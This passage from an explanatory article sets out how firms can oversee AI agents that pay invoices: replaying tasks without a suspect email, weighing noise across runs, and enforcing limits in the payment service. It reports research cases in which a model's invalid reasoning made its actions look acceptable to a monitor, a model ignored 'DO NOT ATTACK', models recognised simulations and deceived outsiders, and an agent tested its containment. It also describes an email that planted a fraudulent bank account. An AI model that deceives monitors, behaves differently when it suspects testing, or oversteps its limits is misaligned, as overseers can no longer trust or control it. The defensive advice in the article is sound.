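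An agent's stated reasons can also mislead a reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The log should include the agent's reasoning because it can help explain errors, but a program that looks for suspicious payments should work from the payments themselves.

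### Running the task again

A manager can't ask her clerk to forget an email and process the invoice afresh, but she can do this with an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues did much the same when they replayed the UK incident with different facts. For the scaffolding invoice, the firm could proceed as follows:

1. Copy the manager's original instruction, the purchase order and last year's contract.
2. Leave out the email that announced the new bank account.
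3. Run the agent again with a simulated payment service, so that no money moves.
4. Compare the new payment request with the original one.

If the agent now chooses the old account, the new number came only from the email. The manager learns this without checking the email for odd phrasing or asking the agent to explain its choice. The firm could automate the comparison for every payment above a certain size.

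One comparison is enough when the difference is this clear. Subtler influences take more runs to detect because a model's choices vary from run to run. Suppose an agent picks Northgate's safety harnesses in 16 of 20 runs when it reads the company's website, and in 12 of 20 when it doesn't. A gap that size could easily be due to chance, so the firm would need many more runs before accusing Northgate of manipulating the agent.

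A rerun also can't distinguish fraud from a genuine change of account, because an honest supplier's notice would change the agent's choice just as a criminal's would. A changed choice is therefore a reason to phone the supplier, not proof of fraud. The firm also has to know which material is clean. The agent had already copied the new account number into the supplier's record, for example, so a rerun that used this record would reproduce the error.

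Models can also behave differently if they suspect a simulation. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its replays because the model recognised simulations too often for AISI to trust the results. This matters more when judging whether an agent would overreach unsupervised than when finding the source of an account number.

### Limits outside the model

Telling an agent not to do something usually helps. When the user's instruction stated the hazard in one sentence, the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested went ahead in 1.1% to 22.0% of runs, far less often than without that sentence. The same sentence had less effect on a page the agent read, so a manager should put her conditions in the instruction rather than in an attached document.

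But 22% is a high failure rate for a payment control, and Mythos 5 sometimes ignored even "DO NOT ATTACK". A limit in the payment service works whatever the model has read and however it interprets its instructions. If the service accepts only listed accounts, the agent can't pay any other. Firms also set limits for staff, but a finance manager usually needs enough authority to deal with unexpected problems, while an agent that pays routine invoices can be limited to one narrow tool. AISI similarly concluded from its incident that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

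Strict limits also block some legitimate payments. If the scaffolding supplier really has changed banks, a list of approved accounts will block the correct payment until someone updates it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that tightening an agent's rules always carries this risk. Wrongly blocked requests are often acceptable for payments, because new accounts are rare and a phone call can resolve each one. They would be harder to accept for an agent that writes to new customers all day.

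A limit also covers only the actions someone thought of. AISI hadn't instructed its models to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. And a limit may not be in place when everyone believes it is. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Before a firm relies on its list of approved accounts, it should have the agent try to pay one dollar to an account not on the list and check that the payment service refuses.
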